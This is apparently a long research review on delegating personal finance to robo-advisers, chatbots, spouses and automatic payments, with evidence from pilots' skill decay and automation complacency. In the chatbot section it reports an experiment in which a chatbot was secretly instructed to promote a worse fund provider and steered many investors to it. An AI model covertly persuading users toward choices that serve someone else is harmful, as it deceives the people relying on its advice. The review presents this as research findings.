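Some people used the robo-adviser for one account and managed others themselves. Brière and Bianchi reported very little spillover between those accounts in the 2022 version of their paper, so the additional logins and better-kept portfolios seem to have depended on the service itself. Nobody tested savers' knowledge or how they would act with the alerts turned off.

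Bianchi and Brière say they can't study the long-run effects on financial capability with their data, though they believe that taking an active part helps people learn. In Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), Bianchi compares the alerts to a fitness tracker, which is useful because it makes people notice their own habits. He says it is still an open question whether this leads to lasting financial sophistication. Brière works for Amundi, which supplied the data and sells the service. She and Bianchi declare no material interest in the research, and an outside body confirmed that their calculations can be reproduced.

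The case for requiring an agent to get confirmation before it acts is therefore stronger on cost and attention than on competence, and it is based on rare prompts. Amundi's savers got about one alert a year, with a real decision to make about a portfolio they had chosen. Ruth and Owen got three notifications in a month, and an agent that asked about every payment would send many more.

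## Money advice from chatbots

Even a chatbot that only gives advice can replace much of the user's own thinking. Someone who asks how to rebalance their pension might learn why a pension holds bonds, or might just copy the answer.

### Two recommendations for the same pension

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave 400 South Korean employees an imaginary pension to invest. All were aged 35 to 55 and had a real workplace pension in which employees bear the investment risk. They divided the money among eleven products, using a table of past returns, risk grades and volatility. Then they saw an AI's recommended split beside their own and could revise their choice. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20), depending on how their final portfolio grew in a simulation running until age 60.

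The recommendations came from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, both among the best available when the experiment ran in spring 2024. Choi and colleagues gave each model the same table and prompt 100 times and used its most common answer. GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common answer 32 times and GPT-4o gave its own 16 times, so someone who asked either model once would probably have received different advice from the recommendation used in the experiment. Participants knew only that an AI had produced the recommendation. Half also saw a short paragraph explaining it.

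| Portfolio | Expected yearly return | Volatility (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's recommendation | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Participants' own choice before advice, on average | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o's recommendation | 2.9% | 3.3% |

After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and on average they went about halfway. GPT-4 Turbo's recommendation put 60% of the money in the five riskiest products and GPT-4o's put 20%, a gap of 40 percentage points. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 14 points. Across all eleven products, participants adopted 37% of the difference between the two recommendations.

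Most people therefore combined the advice with their own first choice. This is reasonable if you can't tell which is better, but it doesn't require understanding either one. The written explanation made no statistically detectable difference to how far people moved (41% with it, 32% without).

Participants' scores on two tests of understanding didn't significantly predict how much closer they moved to the recommendation. They correctly answered an average of 2.3 out of 3 questions about the product table, and six or seven out of eleven on a later quiz of financial literacy and careful reasoning. The quiz comparison is weak because it only separated people with perfect scores from everyone else.

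People's opinions of their own portfolios were more informative. When asked afterwards, 27% believed their original choice had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true of only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, while the others moved 26%. Some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

Choi and colleagues judged quality by the Sharpe ratio, which is the extra return a portfolio offers over a safe product for each unit of risk. Participants whose own portfolio had a lower ratio than the recommendation made larger changes, but they didn't end up significantly closer to the recommendation. This is only a rough test of whether people follow better advice more closely, because the two recommendations had similar ratios and their ranking depends on an assumption about how closely the products'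 returns move together.

### A choice with a right answer

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave investors a choice in which one option was always better. The investors decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six rounds, then picked one of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase plus 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units per purchase plus 3%.

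| Invested each round | Left after A's fees | Left after B's fees |
|---|---|---|
| 45 units | 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 |
| 100 units | 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 |

Market movements multiply both providers' results equally, so they don't change which provider is better. Provider A is better for investments of up to 66 units a round, and Provider B is better for 67 or more.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. Others had to consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one provider, picked at random. The share who chose the better provider was 87% when the chatbot promoted it and only 34% when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Results were much the same when investors knew the chatbot came from a bank that might profit from their choice.

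Among people who invested at least 67 units a round, 88% chose the better provider on their own, but only 48% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The 88% may overstate how well they understood the problem, because anyone who simply picked the lower percentage fee would have been right at those amounts. Someone who chose that way would have had little to say against a chatbot that brought up the other fee.

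Investors could send the chatbot up to ten messages, but the most common number was one. The chatbot nearly always based its argument on fees, and an accurate point about one fee can support the wrong choice. When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini neutrally which provider was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 tests. Investors' choices followed the instructions given to the chatbot, so the quality of those choices depended on the intentions of whoever wrote the instructions.

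### What makes advice look trustworthy

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, studied which features of financial advice impress people who don't check it. They had ChatGPT write advice on eight decisions, including ones about credit card debt and travel insurance. They then rewrote each answer in the measured tone of a certified financial planner and in the chatty style of an online forum, keeping the main facts, core reasoning and recommendation the same. Each of 285 Americans rated four pieces of advice, with a correct source label, a wrong one or none.

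The planner's style improved ratings of the advice's clarity, reasoning and fit by a third of a standard deviation compared with the original AI style. Worries about harmful or misleading advice also fell by a quarter of a standard deviation with the planner's style. An "expert" label made the source seem more knowledgeable, whatever the style. People also gave higher ratings to advice about situations they found familiar.

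In a final task, participants ranked all three versions of the advice on a new decision. Forty-seven percent put the planner's version first and 24% put the AI version first, and the results were similar without labels. Two-thirds said that clear reasoning had influenced their ranking, and only 7% mentioned the source. But all three versions had the same core reasoning, so some of what people took for better reasoning was probably better presentation.

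Participants responded to the stakes as well as the style, sensibly worrying more about harm when the stakes were high. None of the versions gave bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether the planner's tone would have led people to accept it. But a chatbot can produce that tone on request, so the tone doesn't indicate whether the advice is sound.

### Correcting a mistaken belief

The best evidence that chatbots can improve people's understanding of money comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) ran three experiments with American adults who worked full-time. Participants rated their agreement with ten statements from −100 to 100, without knowing that all ten were common misconceptions. One was that trading costs nothing if there is no commission.

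Participants then explained why they believed the misconception they had rated highest, and this explanation opened a conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers had told GPT-4o to argue the opposite and address the person's own reasons, and had given it finance professors' arguments against the misconception.

In the first experiment, 239 people had this conversation and another about a matter of opinion, such as whether cats make better pets than dogs. Agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with the opinion, or about 18 points more after adjusting for how strongly people initially held each belief. On average, participants ended up unsure about the misconception instead of rejecting it. The change was still present when they were retested at least ten days later, although only 41% returned.

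The second experiment, with 721 people, compared this chatbot with three alternatives.

| What participants did | Change in agreement, relative to the unrelated task | Share who became more convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot told to correct them | −49 points | 8% |
| Discussed the belief with a chatbot told to stay neutral | +2 points | 28% |
| Wrote down their own reasons | +1 point | 20% |
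| Did an unrelated task | 0 | 11% |

The small average changes in the second and third rows could be due to chance. But significantly more people in those groups than in the group that did the unrelated task became more convinced of something false.

Zaino reports in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* that So told a conference that off-the-shelf chatbots do little to correct misconceptions, partly because they tend to agree with users. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The neutral chatbot was instructed not to change anyone's mind, unlike an ordinary chatbot. It also lacked the professors' arguments, and only the correcting chatbot held a conversation of several turns. The paper puts more weight on inconsistency, because GPT-4o sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed when asked repeatedly about the same misconception. Newer models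 may do better.

The 49-point effect may also be an overestimate. Ross and colleagues excluded people who sent fewer than three relevant messages, but only from the group with the correcting chatbot. This removed more than a fifth of that group, probably including many who weren't interested in being corrected.

It is also unclear how much people understood. In the third experiment, the chatbot matched its language to each person's knowledge of finance or deliberately pitched it too low or too high. Agreement fell by 54 points when the level was right and by about 26 when it was too low. Arguments full of graduate-level jargon reduced agreement at least as much as those at the right level, even though people can't have followed all of them. Ross and colleagues suggest that difficult language may make a chatbot seem more expert. If so, some participants changed their minds for the same reason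 others preferred the planner's tone.

The researchers didn't ask participants to explain the corrected idea or use it in a decision. Participants' beliefs did become more accurate, which has some value. But the chatbot that corrected them and the one that promoted the worse fund both had instructions to persuade, and the first helped people because the researchers had told it to argue for something true.

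### Feeling more capable

Talking to a chatbot can also make people overrate themselves. In *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability* (Croom, 2025), participants used a fictional tool powered by ChatGPT to answer questions about two companies' results. One group typed questions into a chat and watched the replies appear word by word. Another read the same questions and replies on a static page.

The chat group rated their ability to answer such questions without help more highly, yet they did worse on a quiz. People who read the static page rated themselves about the same as people who had no AI. In a later experiment, chatting inflated self-ratings on a complex task but not on a simpler one. Croom argues that a conversation makes it hard for people to tell where their own ability ends and the tool's begins. This miscalibration could stop people from noticing that they need to learn more.

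People's own reports of what they learn from chatbots are hard to trust. *Learning From AI‐Generated Financial Educational Content* (2026) found that ChatGPT-written lessons on budgeting, debt and investing increased how much people said they knew. Those who already knew more about finance reported larger gains.

### Finished answers

A chatbot seems able to teach people something when the conversation focuses on a belief they hold and their reasons for it. Suppose Owen says he doesn't need bonds because shares always win in the end. A chatbot can make him think about his own plan by asking what he would do if shares halved the year before he retired. If he asks only what to buy and sell, he can follow the answer without learning why. The Korean participants received this kind of answer, a complete column of percentages. In the British debt trial, a tool that worked out the repayments did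 little to improve people's ability to choose them alone. No experiment has compared the two kinds of chatbot and then tested people without either.

A chatbot's advice also depends on what the user thinks to mention. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* imagines a retiree who follows a chatbot's confident advice on when to claim her state pension, though the chatbot may have ignored that her spouse is younger and in poor health. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that chatbots' recommendations varied with what people wrote and with their financial literacy. MIT Sloan reports that prompts drawing on financial theory produced better advice on saving and spending, but not on rebalancing. People who know little about finance may therefore get worse advice and be less able to notice. If relying on a chatbot weakened someone's understanding, their questions would probably get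 worse too.

These experiments were too short to show whether that happens over years. Most took a single session, and the longest follow-up was about ten days. They can show whether people defer to a chatbot on one occasion, but someone who consults one every month for five years might gradually learn what to ask, or might stop thinking about the question at all.

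## Leaving money to a spouse or to automatic payment

In many couples, one partner manages the money and the other hardly thinks about it, sometimes for decades. Millions of people also pay their bills and credit cards automatically. Both arrangements have lasted long enough for researchers to look for slow effects that an experiment with a chatbot would miss.

### What the other partner doesn't learn

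The partner who manages a couple's money usually knows more about money than the other does. Doing the job may have taught them, or the couple may have given the job to whoever already knew more. Ward and Lynch (2019), in *On a Need-to-Know Basis*, tried to tell these explanations apart. They asked people how long they had been with their partner and how much of the financial responsibility they carried, then tested their financial knowledge with 13 questions. According to Eisenberg's *Dangers Spouses Face When They're Left Out of Money Decisions*, they interviewed roughly 275 people for the paper.

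New partners had about equal financial knowledge, and the gap was wider among couples who had been together longer. People with most of the responsibility for managing the money scored higher the longer their relationship had lasted, while people with little responsibility did not. If couples gave the job to the better-informed partner, the gap should exist from the beginning.

A gap like this could also appear without anyone learning anything. Partners might swap roles until the more knowledgeable one has the job, or the couples who stay together might differ from those who split up. In a second study, Ward and Lynch found that neither role switching nor changes in the sample could explain the pattern. They also asked new couples how they had divided the work. Ward said the finances went to the partner "who hated it the least" and was doing less of the other housework, according to McCombs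 School of Business' *Is Your Partner Wrecking Your Financial Literacy?*

That answer doesn't rule out the possibility that people who mind financial matters less learn more about them over the years, whether or not they handle the couple's finances. Derek Tharp, a finance professor who reviewed the study for financial planners, notes that people who took on the finances were also more confident about finding financial information. He mainly criticizes Ward and Lynch for comparing different couples at different stages instead of following the same people over time.

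An experiment with new couples makes it more likely that responsibility itself affects how much people learn about money. Ward and Lynch gave people false feedback about how much their partner knew about money and health. Those who believed their partner knew a lot about health but little about money were much more likely to learn and remember new financial information, even if they felt insecure about the subject. Because the feedback was false, the partner's real ability can't explain this result. The experiment shows that people learn less when they think someone else will handle the matter, but it can't show how large the effect becomes over a marriage.

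Accounts differ on whether the partner who doesn't handle the finances becomes less financially competent. Tharp describes a decline, and the McCombs article says that some people may decline, but Ward and Lynch's own summary says only that low responsibility was not associated with gains. Because each person was tested only once, it is safer to conclude that these partners didn't gain than that they declined. This is therefore mainly a case of forgone learning, closer to the position of Ruth's daughter than to Ruth's. Tharp adds that when couples shared the responsibility equally, both partners seemed to gain a little.

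Ward and Lynch also tested partners separately on decisions such as choosing a car loan or an investment fund. The partner with more responsibility for the couple's finances did better. The other partner did poorly even when given the chance to read expert information first, and those who had left the most financial responsibility to their partner for the longest time were the least likely to read it.

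### Women who learn before they are widowed

Women tend to outlive their husbands, so a wife who leaves the finances to her husband will probably need to manage them one day. Hsu (2016), in *Aging and Strategic Learning*, modelled when it would make sense for her to learn. In the model, the knowledge is no use to her until she is a widow. Learning long before then is worth less to her because people care less about distant benefits and some knowledge fades or goes out of date.

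Hsu illustrates the model with a discount factor of 0.97 a year and a 3% yearly loss of knowledge. Something a wife learns *n* years before widowhood is then worth (0.97 × 0.97)*ⁿ* times as much as if she learned it just in time.

| Years before widowhood | Value of learning, compared with learning just in time |
|---|---|
| 30 | 16% |
| 15 | 40% |
| 5 | 74% |

She should therefore learn little at first and more as widowhood approaches. She shouldn't leave everything to the end, because learning takes time.

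Hsu tested this on 224 American couples from a 2008 survey of people over 50 and their spouses. Each partner judged 24 financial statements true or false and said how sure they were. Wives scored 0.37 standard deviations lower than their husbands on average, and only 16% of wives said they were the one who knew most about the family's finances. The average wife could expect to be widowed in 15 years, according to life tables. The gap was about 0.04 standard deviations smaller for each year closer a wife was to her expected widowhood. At that rate, about 80% of the wives would catch up with their husbands before then.

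These couples too answered only once, so the narrowing gap might mean that older husbands were declining. Hsu adjusted for both partners' scores on tests of memory, reasoning and mental speed, and the result held. She then used a larger survey that questioned the same women repeatedly between 2002 and 2010. As widowhood approached, they were more likely to follow the stock market, to be willing to estimate the chance that share prices would rise, and to be right about the direction. These are crude measures of financial knowledge, but they track changes in the women rather than in the gap between them and their husbands.

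In the 2008 data, the gap narrowed among wives who did not already run the finances. Among the few who did, Hsu found no clear pattern, as her model would predict.

Ward and Lynch found no gains in financial knowledge among partners with little responsibility for the finances, while Hsu found gains among wives who had left the finances to their husbands. These findings can both be right if people learn about money when they expect to need the knowledge. An older woman can anticipate being widowed, but a thirty-year-old in a happy relationship has little reason to prepare for managing alone.

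### When it makes sense not to know

Economists have an argument for leaving money to someone else. *Optimal Financial Knowledge and Wealth Inequality* (2015), for instance, treats financial knowledge as an investment that people choose to make, much like education. If the investment doesn't pay, a sensible person won't make it. For a couple, the argument needs three premises:

1. Learning about money takes time and effort that could go to something else.
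2. The partner who does the job is competent and acts in both partners' interests.
3. The other partner can learn when the need arises.

If all three hold, one partner can reasonably know very little, even if that partner has more talent for finance. Tharp gives the example of a company's chief financial officer who leaves the household accounts to a stay-at-home spouse because the family gains more from the hours the officer spends at work.

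Learning about finance takes effort, and putting it off may make it harder. The ability to reason through unfamiliar problems declines with age, and in Hsu's data, wives who were better at it knew more about finance relative to their husbands. Learning would still take effort with an AI money agent. The agent could make it easier by explaining what it does, but it also reduces the reward for learning, since the work gets done anyway. On balance, the temptation not to learn probably grows.

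People find it difficult to judge their partner's financial competence. *Subjective Knowledge Differences within Couples Predict Influence over Shared Financial Decisions* (Olson and Rick, 2023) found that people's estimates of their partner's knowledge are influenced by the partner's own estimate. A confident spouse can therefore win undeserved trust. Partners also do not always want the same thing. *Financial infidelity imbalances appear to hurt both relationship and financial health* (PsyPost) describes research on couples in which one partner tends to keep financial secrets and the other is open. The researchers suggested that such couples struggle to form shared goals, which makes it harder to build wealth together.

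Anyone who plans to replace one trusted person with another risks fraud. Hsu points out that a widow who wants to hand her finances to a professional or a relative must know enough to choose someone honest and to notice if they are cheating her. If she knows she can't tell whether someone is honest and trusts nobody, she may keep everything in cash and miss out on investment returns.

An AI agent's competence is easier to check than a husband's, because outsiders can give the same system the same problem many times. The model that Greubel and colleagues tested nearly always named the better fund provider, but it promoted the worse one when they told it to. A husband who picks a poor savings account usually loses money along with his wife, while the company behind an agent may earn a commission from the same choice. It may therefore be safer to assume that an agent is competent than that a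 spouse is, but it is less safe to assume that the agent shares the person's interests.

Hsu's results are the best support for the idea that people can learn when they need to, but the wives she studied had years of warning. If her financial knowledge grew by 0.04 standard deviations a year, the average wife would take about nine years to catch up with her husband. A new widow under pressure would presumably learn faster, though Hsu had no data on that. She expects women whose husbands die unexpectedly to have to catch up, or to end up worse off. Even a widow who catches up may not know enough if her husband knew little himself.

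Warning doesn't always help, either. Hsu cites her earlier work with Robert Willis on couples in which the partner who managed the money was losing mental ability. The other partner eventually took over, but often well after the manager began having trouble handling money. Couples who had to manage their own retirement accounts switched much earlier than those who only received a regular income. Ward and Lynch's decision tasks also showed that people who haven't handled finances for years may not read the help they are given.

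Life tables estimate how long a spouse will live, but no similar table predicts when a bank will block an agent. If Owen's agent stopped working tomorrow, he would have had no reason to prepare, though he could replace it much more easily than a widow can replace her husband. He would not need to learn how to run a pension himself, as long as he could choose a good replacement and tell whether it was doing its job. The argument from specialisation therefore works quite well for practical skills that any decent agent can supply, but badly for financial judgment, which people need to choose and supervise the agent.

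### Prices that people stop seeing

Automatic payment takes over much less than a spouse does, because it only sends the money and makes no decisions. Even so, people behave differently once they no longer have to pay by hand.

Finkelstein (2009), in *E-ZTAX*, studied American drivers who pay tolls with an electronic tag instead of cash. She surveyed 214 people who had driven to an antiques show on the Massachusetts Turnpike and used an earlier telephone survey of 362 regular users of the bridges and tunnels between New Jersey and New York. Both groups were asked what toll they had paid on their latest trip.

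| Response | Paid electronically | Paid cash |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts: would not guess at first | 62% | 2% |
| Massachusetts: gave the wrong toll | 85% | 31% |
| New York and New Jersey: did not know or refused | 38% | 20% |
| New York and New Jersey: gave the wrong toll, among those who answered | 83% | 40% |

The New York comparison is a little unfair because drivers with tags had more to remember. Their tolls were $5 at peak times and $4 otherwise, while cash drivers always paid $6. In Massachusetts, few of the drivers had used a stretch with an electronic discount, and the difference remained after Finkelstein adjusted for age, education, local income and the value of the car.

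In Massachusetts, drivers who paid tolls electronically and misjudged the amount guessed $1.33 too high on average, when the typical toll was about $1.15. Electronic payers also seem to have reacted less when tolls changed. Across American toll roads, bridges and tunnels, Finkelstein found that higher tolls put off fewer drivers once more of them paid electronically.

Toll authorities also changed their behaviour. Finkelstein collected the toll histories of 123 facilities, going back 50 years on average. By 2005, 87 of them had introduced electronic payment. She estimates that once drivers paid about 60% of tolls electronically, tolls were 20% to 40% higher than they would otherwise have been. The timing of increases also depended less on local elections, which suggests that raising tolls had become less risky politically. When many people stop watching a price, whoever sets it has less reason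 to keep it down, and even drivers who still pay cash may have to pay more.

Something similar may have happened with electricity, except that people changed how much they used. Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, argues that customers who never open a bill come to underestimate the price of electricity. He tested this with a South Carolina utility's records from 1994 to 2010, comparing customers' use before and after they signed up for automatic payment with the use of customers who did not. Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015) reports that households used 4% to 6% more power after signing up and businesses used 8% more. Low-income households that signed up to spread their costs evenly over the year used 7% more.

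As with the robo-advisers, something else may have changed when people signed up. A couple with a new baby might automate their bills to save time and also run the heating more.

Neither study tested anyone's skills, but a loss of skill isn't needed to explain the results. A driver with an electronic tag can still count out the right money, and a customer who hasn't opened a bill for three years can still read one, but they have stopped seeing the price. Showing it to them again might be enough to reverse the effect. Sexton suggests that utilities ask customers to open an email, read a text or visit a website at least once a month before a payment goes through. This is a simple form of confirm-before-act, but he had not tested it.

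When people pay a bill automatically, they stop watching the price, and nobody else watches it for them. An AI money agent can watch it. If Ruth's agent detects that her broadband has gone up by £8 and finds a better deal, the company has more reason to keep its prices down than it did when she ignored the bill. But even if the agent finds the cheapest electricity tariff, Owen decides how long to leave the heating on, so the couple still need some idea of what heating costs.

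### Credit cards on the minimum payment

Automatic payment made credit card customers 20 to 29 percentage points more likely to make at least the minimum payment, more than doubling the usual rate, according to *To Pay or Autopay?* (Wang, 2024). The study compared customers before and after the financial technology company that ran the card abruptly changed its practices. A small nudge accounted for half of all enrolment, and people who enrolled when they opened the account tended to stay enrolled.

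Paying the minimum on a credit card automatically helps people avoid late fees, but it clears the debt slowly. Using detailed transaction data, Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues (2022) found in *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments* that people who set up these automatic payments stopped making the occasional larger payments they had made before. On a card that charges 2% a month, skipping an extra £300 payment adds £6 of interest in the first month, and interest keeps accruing until the cardholder pays the money off. In the study, the additional interest came to considerably more than the late fees people avoided. Sakaguchi and colleagues attribute about 8% of all the interest ever paid to this effect.

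Researchers attribute the extra credit card debt under automatic minimum payments to a loss of attention, because automatic payment gives people less reason to look at the balance. Prompts to pay the whole balance or a larger amount counteracted the effect, according to the American Marketing Association's *How Default Minimum Payments Lead to More Credit Card Debt* (2023). This fits the explanation, since a prompt can restore attention at once but is unlikely to restore a lost skill so quickly.

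Some of the same researchers later found that inattention is only part of the explanation. In a field experiment reported in *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers*, Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2023) changed the choices that cardholders saw when setting up automatic payment, to steer them away from the minimum. The share who chose to pay only the minimum automatically fell from 36.9% to 9.6%. After seven payment cycles, however, their debts were no lower. Many had picked an amount only slightly above the minimum, and those with automatic payments paid less manually. Others had not enrolled in automatic payment, and so missed more payments.

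In a 2024 version of the paper, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues conclude that the best explanation is that cardholders often lacked ready cash. Some of the people in the earlier data may also have switched to the minimum because money was getting tight, and would have stopped making larger payments anyway. A reminder can't help people who don't have the money to pay more. For those who do, an AI agent with access to their bank and card accounts could pay off more of the card whenever there was cash to spare, which would reduce their interest even if they never looked at the balance again.

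## Airline pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots are a good case for studying skill decay. Unlike most people who leave their finances to a spouse or to automatic payments, pilots become experts before they delegate. They learn to fly by hand, pass demanding tests, and then spend much of their careers supervising computers. Researchers can also put them in a simulator, switch the computers off and measure what they can still do.

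### What the computers do and what pilots still do

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes several systems that take over different parts of the pilot's work. The flight director calculates how to move the controls to hold a course, altitude or speed, and displays the result. The autopilot moves the controls itself, and the autothrottle sets the engine power.

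The flight management computer handles most of the navigation. Pilots enter the whole route in advance, as a series of points with courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from each point to the next. Another system monitors for faults and recommends responses to many of them.

Pilots still have to supervise all this and take over if it fails. When the computer picks a new place to start descending, they should check it with a rough calculation of their own. When it turns onto a new course, they should look at the chart. Many airlines also let them switch systems off now and then to practise.

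### Sixteen pilots without their usual help

In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills, such as scanning instruments and moving the controls, as long as they had learned them well. But their mental skills, such as remembering procedures and picturing where the aircraft was, had deteriorated significantly. Airline pilots don't stop flying, so Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether supervising the computers is enough to keep both kinds of skill.

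The volunteers were 16 pilots who flew Boeing 747-400s for U.S. airlines and had an average of 17,844 flight hours. In the hand-flying test, they followed a stored route on autopilot, then by hand with the flight director's guidance, then by hand using only the basic instruments. Being more than 10 knots off the target speed or 300 feet off the target altitude counted as an error.

During the descent, pilots missed 4 of 48 speed targets on autopilot, 11 when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7 when flying by hand without it. They missed 1, 5 and 5 altitude targets in the same three conditions. These differences weren't statistically significant, though a test of 16 people could easily fail to detect a moderate difference. Pilots had more trouble in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions. Their hand-flying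 had still held up fairly well, given that only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

The pilots then had to navigate without the flight management computer, using older equipment that relies on radio beacons. All 16 had trained on this equipment, but none still practised with it.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error (out of 16) |
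|---|---|
| Tuning in to the beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Identifying where to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Nearly all could still work the equipment, but they went wrong when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

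Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the fault warnings and made some instruments give false readings. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with the altimeter, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. Only nine pilots diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. Pilots who said they practised puzzling faults in their regular training did no better than the rest, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar faults.

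Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using the computers, and the study had no comparison group that had flown without the computers. It therefore can't establish how much skill the pilots had lost, or rule out that some had never been good at these tasks. Skill decay is still the most likely explanation, since all of them reported thorough early training in navigation and no recent practice.

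Managing money depends almost entirely on mental tasks. Owen needs to know what his pension holds, remember why he chose that mix and notice when it has drifted. He has no equivalent of the hand-eye skills that pilots practised until they became automatic. If his abilities fade like a pilot's, they will probably follow the pattern of pilots' mental skills, which faded more than their hand-eye skills.

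### When pilots' minds wander

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. They were thinking about something unrelated 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew by hand without it.

Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering statistically accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Because the study had only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Mind-wandering was not significantly related to errors in hand-flying.

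Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their navigation skills if they let their minds wander while the computer navigates, rather than following along. But a pilot who is distracted in the simulator might make more errors that day even if she had kept up her skills. Some pilots may also be less conscientious, which could explain both their wandering minds and their errors. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have some pilots follow the computer's work closely for months and then compare their skills with those of other pilots.

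The distinction matters for AI money agents because confirm-before-act lets users follow along but doesn't require it. If Casner and colleagues are right, Ruth could keep much of her competence by working out for herself why the agent proposed moving her savings, but approving the transfer while thinking about something else would do little to preserve it.

### Recent practice and total experience

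Experience usually protects against forgetting. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested whether this holds for pilots, using 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. The study compared captains and first officers on short-haul and long-haul routes. Short-haul pilots land far more often than long-haul pilots, and captains have more experience than first officers, so each of the four groups had a different combination of practice and experience. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) gives the group averages.

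| Group | Total flight hours | Landings in the past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Each pilot flew a ten-minute simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind, light rain and low cloud. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. The researchers measured how far each pilot strayed from the path marked by the runway's guidance beams.

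Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than total flight hours or time since flight school did. Long-haul first officers had twice the flight hours of short-haul first officers but had made about a seventh as many recent landings.

Aircraft type may explain part of the difference, because the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the much heavier A340. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but they aren't identical. Pilots also weren't assigned to fleets at random, although the researchers selected randomly within each fleet.

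*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, shows the size of the gap more clearly. The study, which seems to be an earlier part of the same project, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Seven captains and two first officers strayed beyond the limits for a pilot's licence. Chance might explain the difference between such small numbers, but the captains' typical deviation was also more than twice that of the first officers.

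Casner and colleagues found hand-flying skills largely intact partly because they used a more lenient test. They counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while the licensing limit in the European study was one dot on that scale. They also used volunteers, who may be more confident in their flying than pilots assigned by their employer. The studies suggest that hand-flying becomes less precise without practice but usually remains good enough to land the aircraft.

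Pilots may not notice their skills declining. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline licence. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, Gillen also found that pilots overrated their skills. Ruth's fifteen years of paying bills could make her similarly overconfident after a few years with an agent.

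### The complacency experiment

Even people who have kept all their skills won't use them on a problem they don't notice. The classic experiment on automation complacency tested this over a few hours, too short for anyone to lose much skill. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three tasks on one computer screen. The participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in an aircraft's tanks. Software handled the third task, monitoring four gauges for faults and correcting them.

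The gauges developed 16 faults every ten minutes. The software caught either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%), and participants had ten seconds to spot each one it missed. The software's reliability stayed the same for some participants and switched between the two rates every ten minutes for others.

After the first 40 minutes, participants whose software varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the faults that it missed. Those whose software had constant reliability continued to miss many more. When the software stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but didn't catch up.

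Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the constant rate was high or low. The worse software missed seven faults every ten minutes, so the people using it had plenty of evidence that they should watch it. The researchers think people quickly form a fixed view of a system that behaves consistently, and then stop questioning it.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people. A difference between constant and varying automation reliability emerged after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the faults very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. They could see the faults, but their attention was elsewhere when they had other work.

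The instructions probably encouraged this. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the software would handle the gauges, but also warned them that the software was unreliable and needed supervision. Both groups got the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between them, but they may have made everyone less vigilant.

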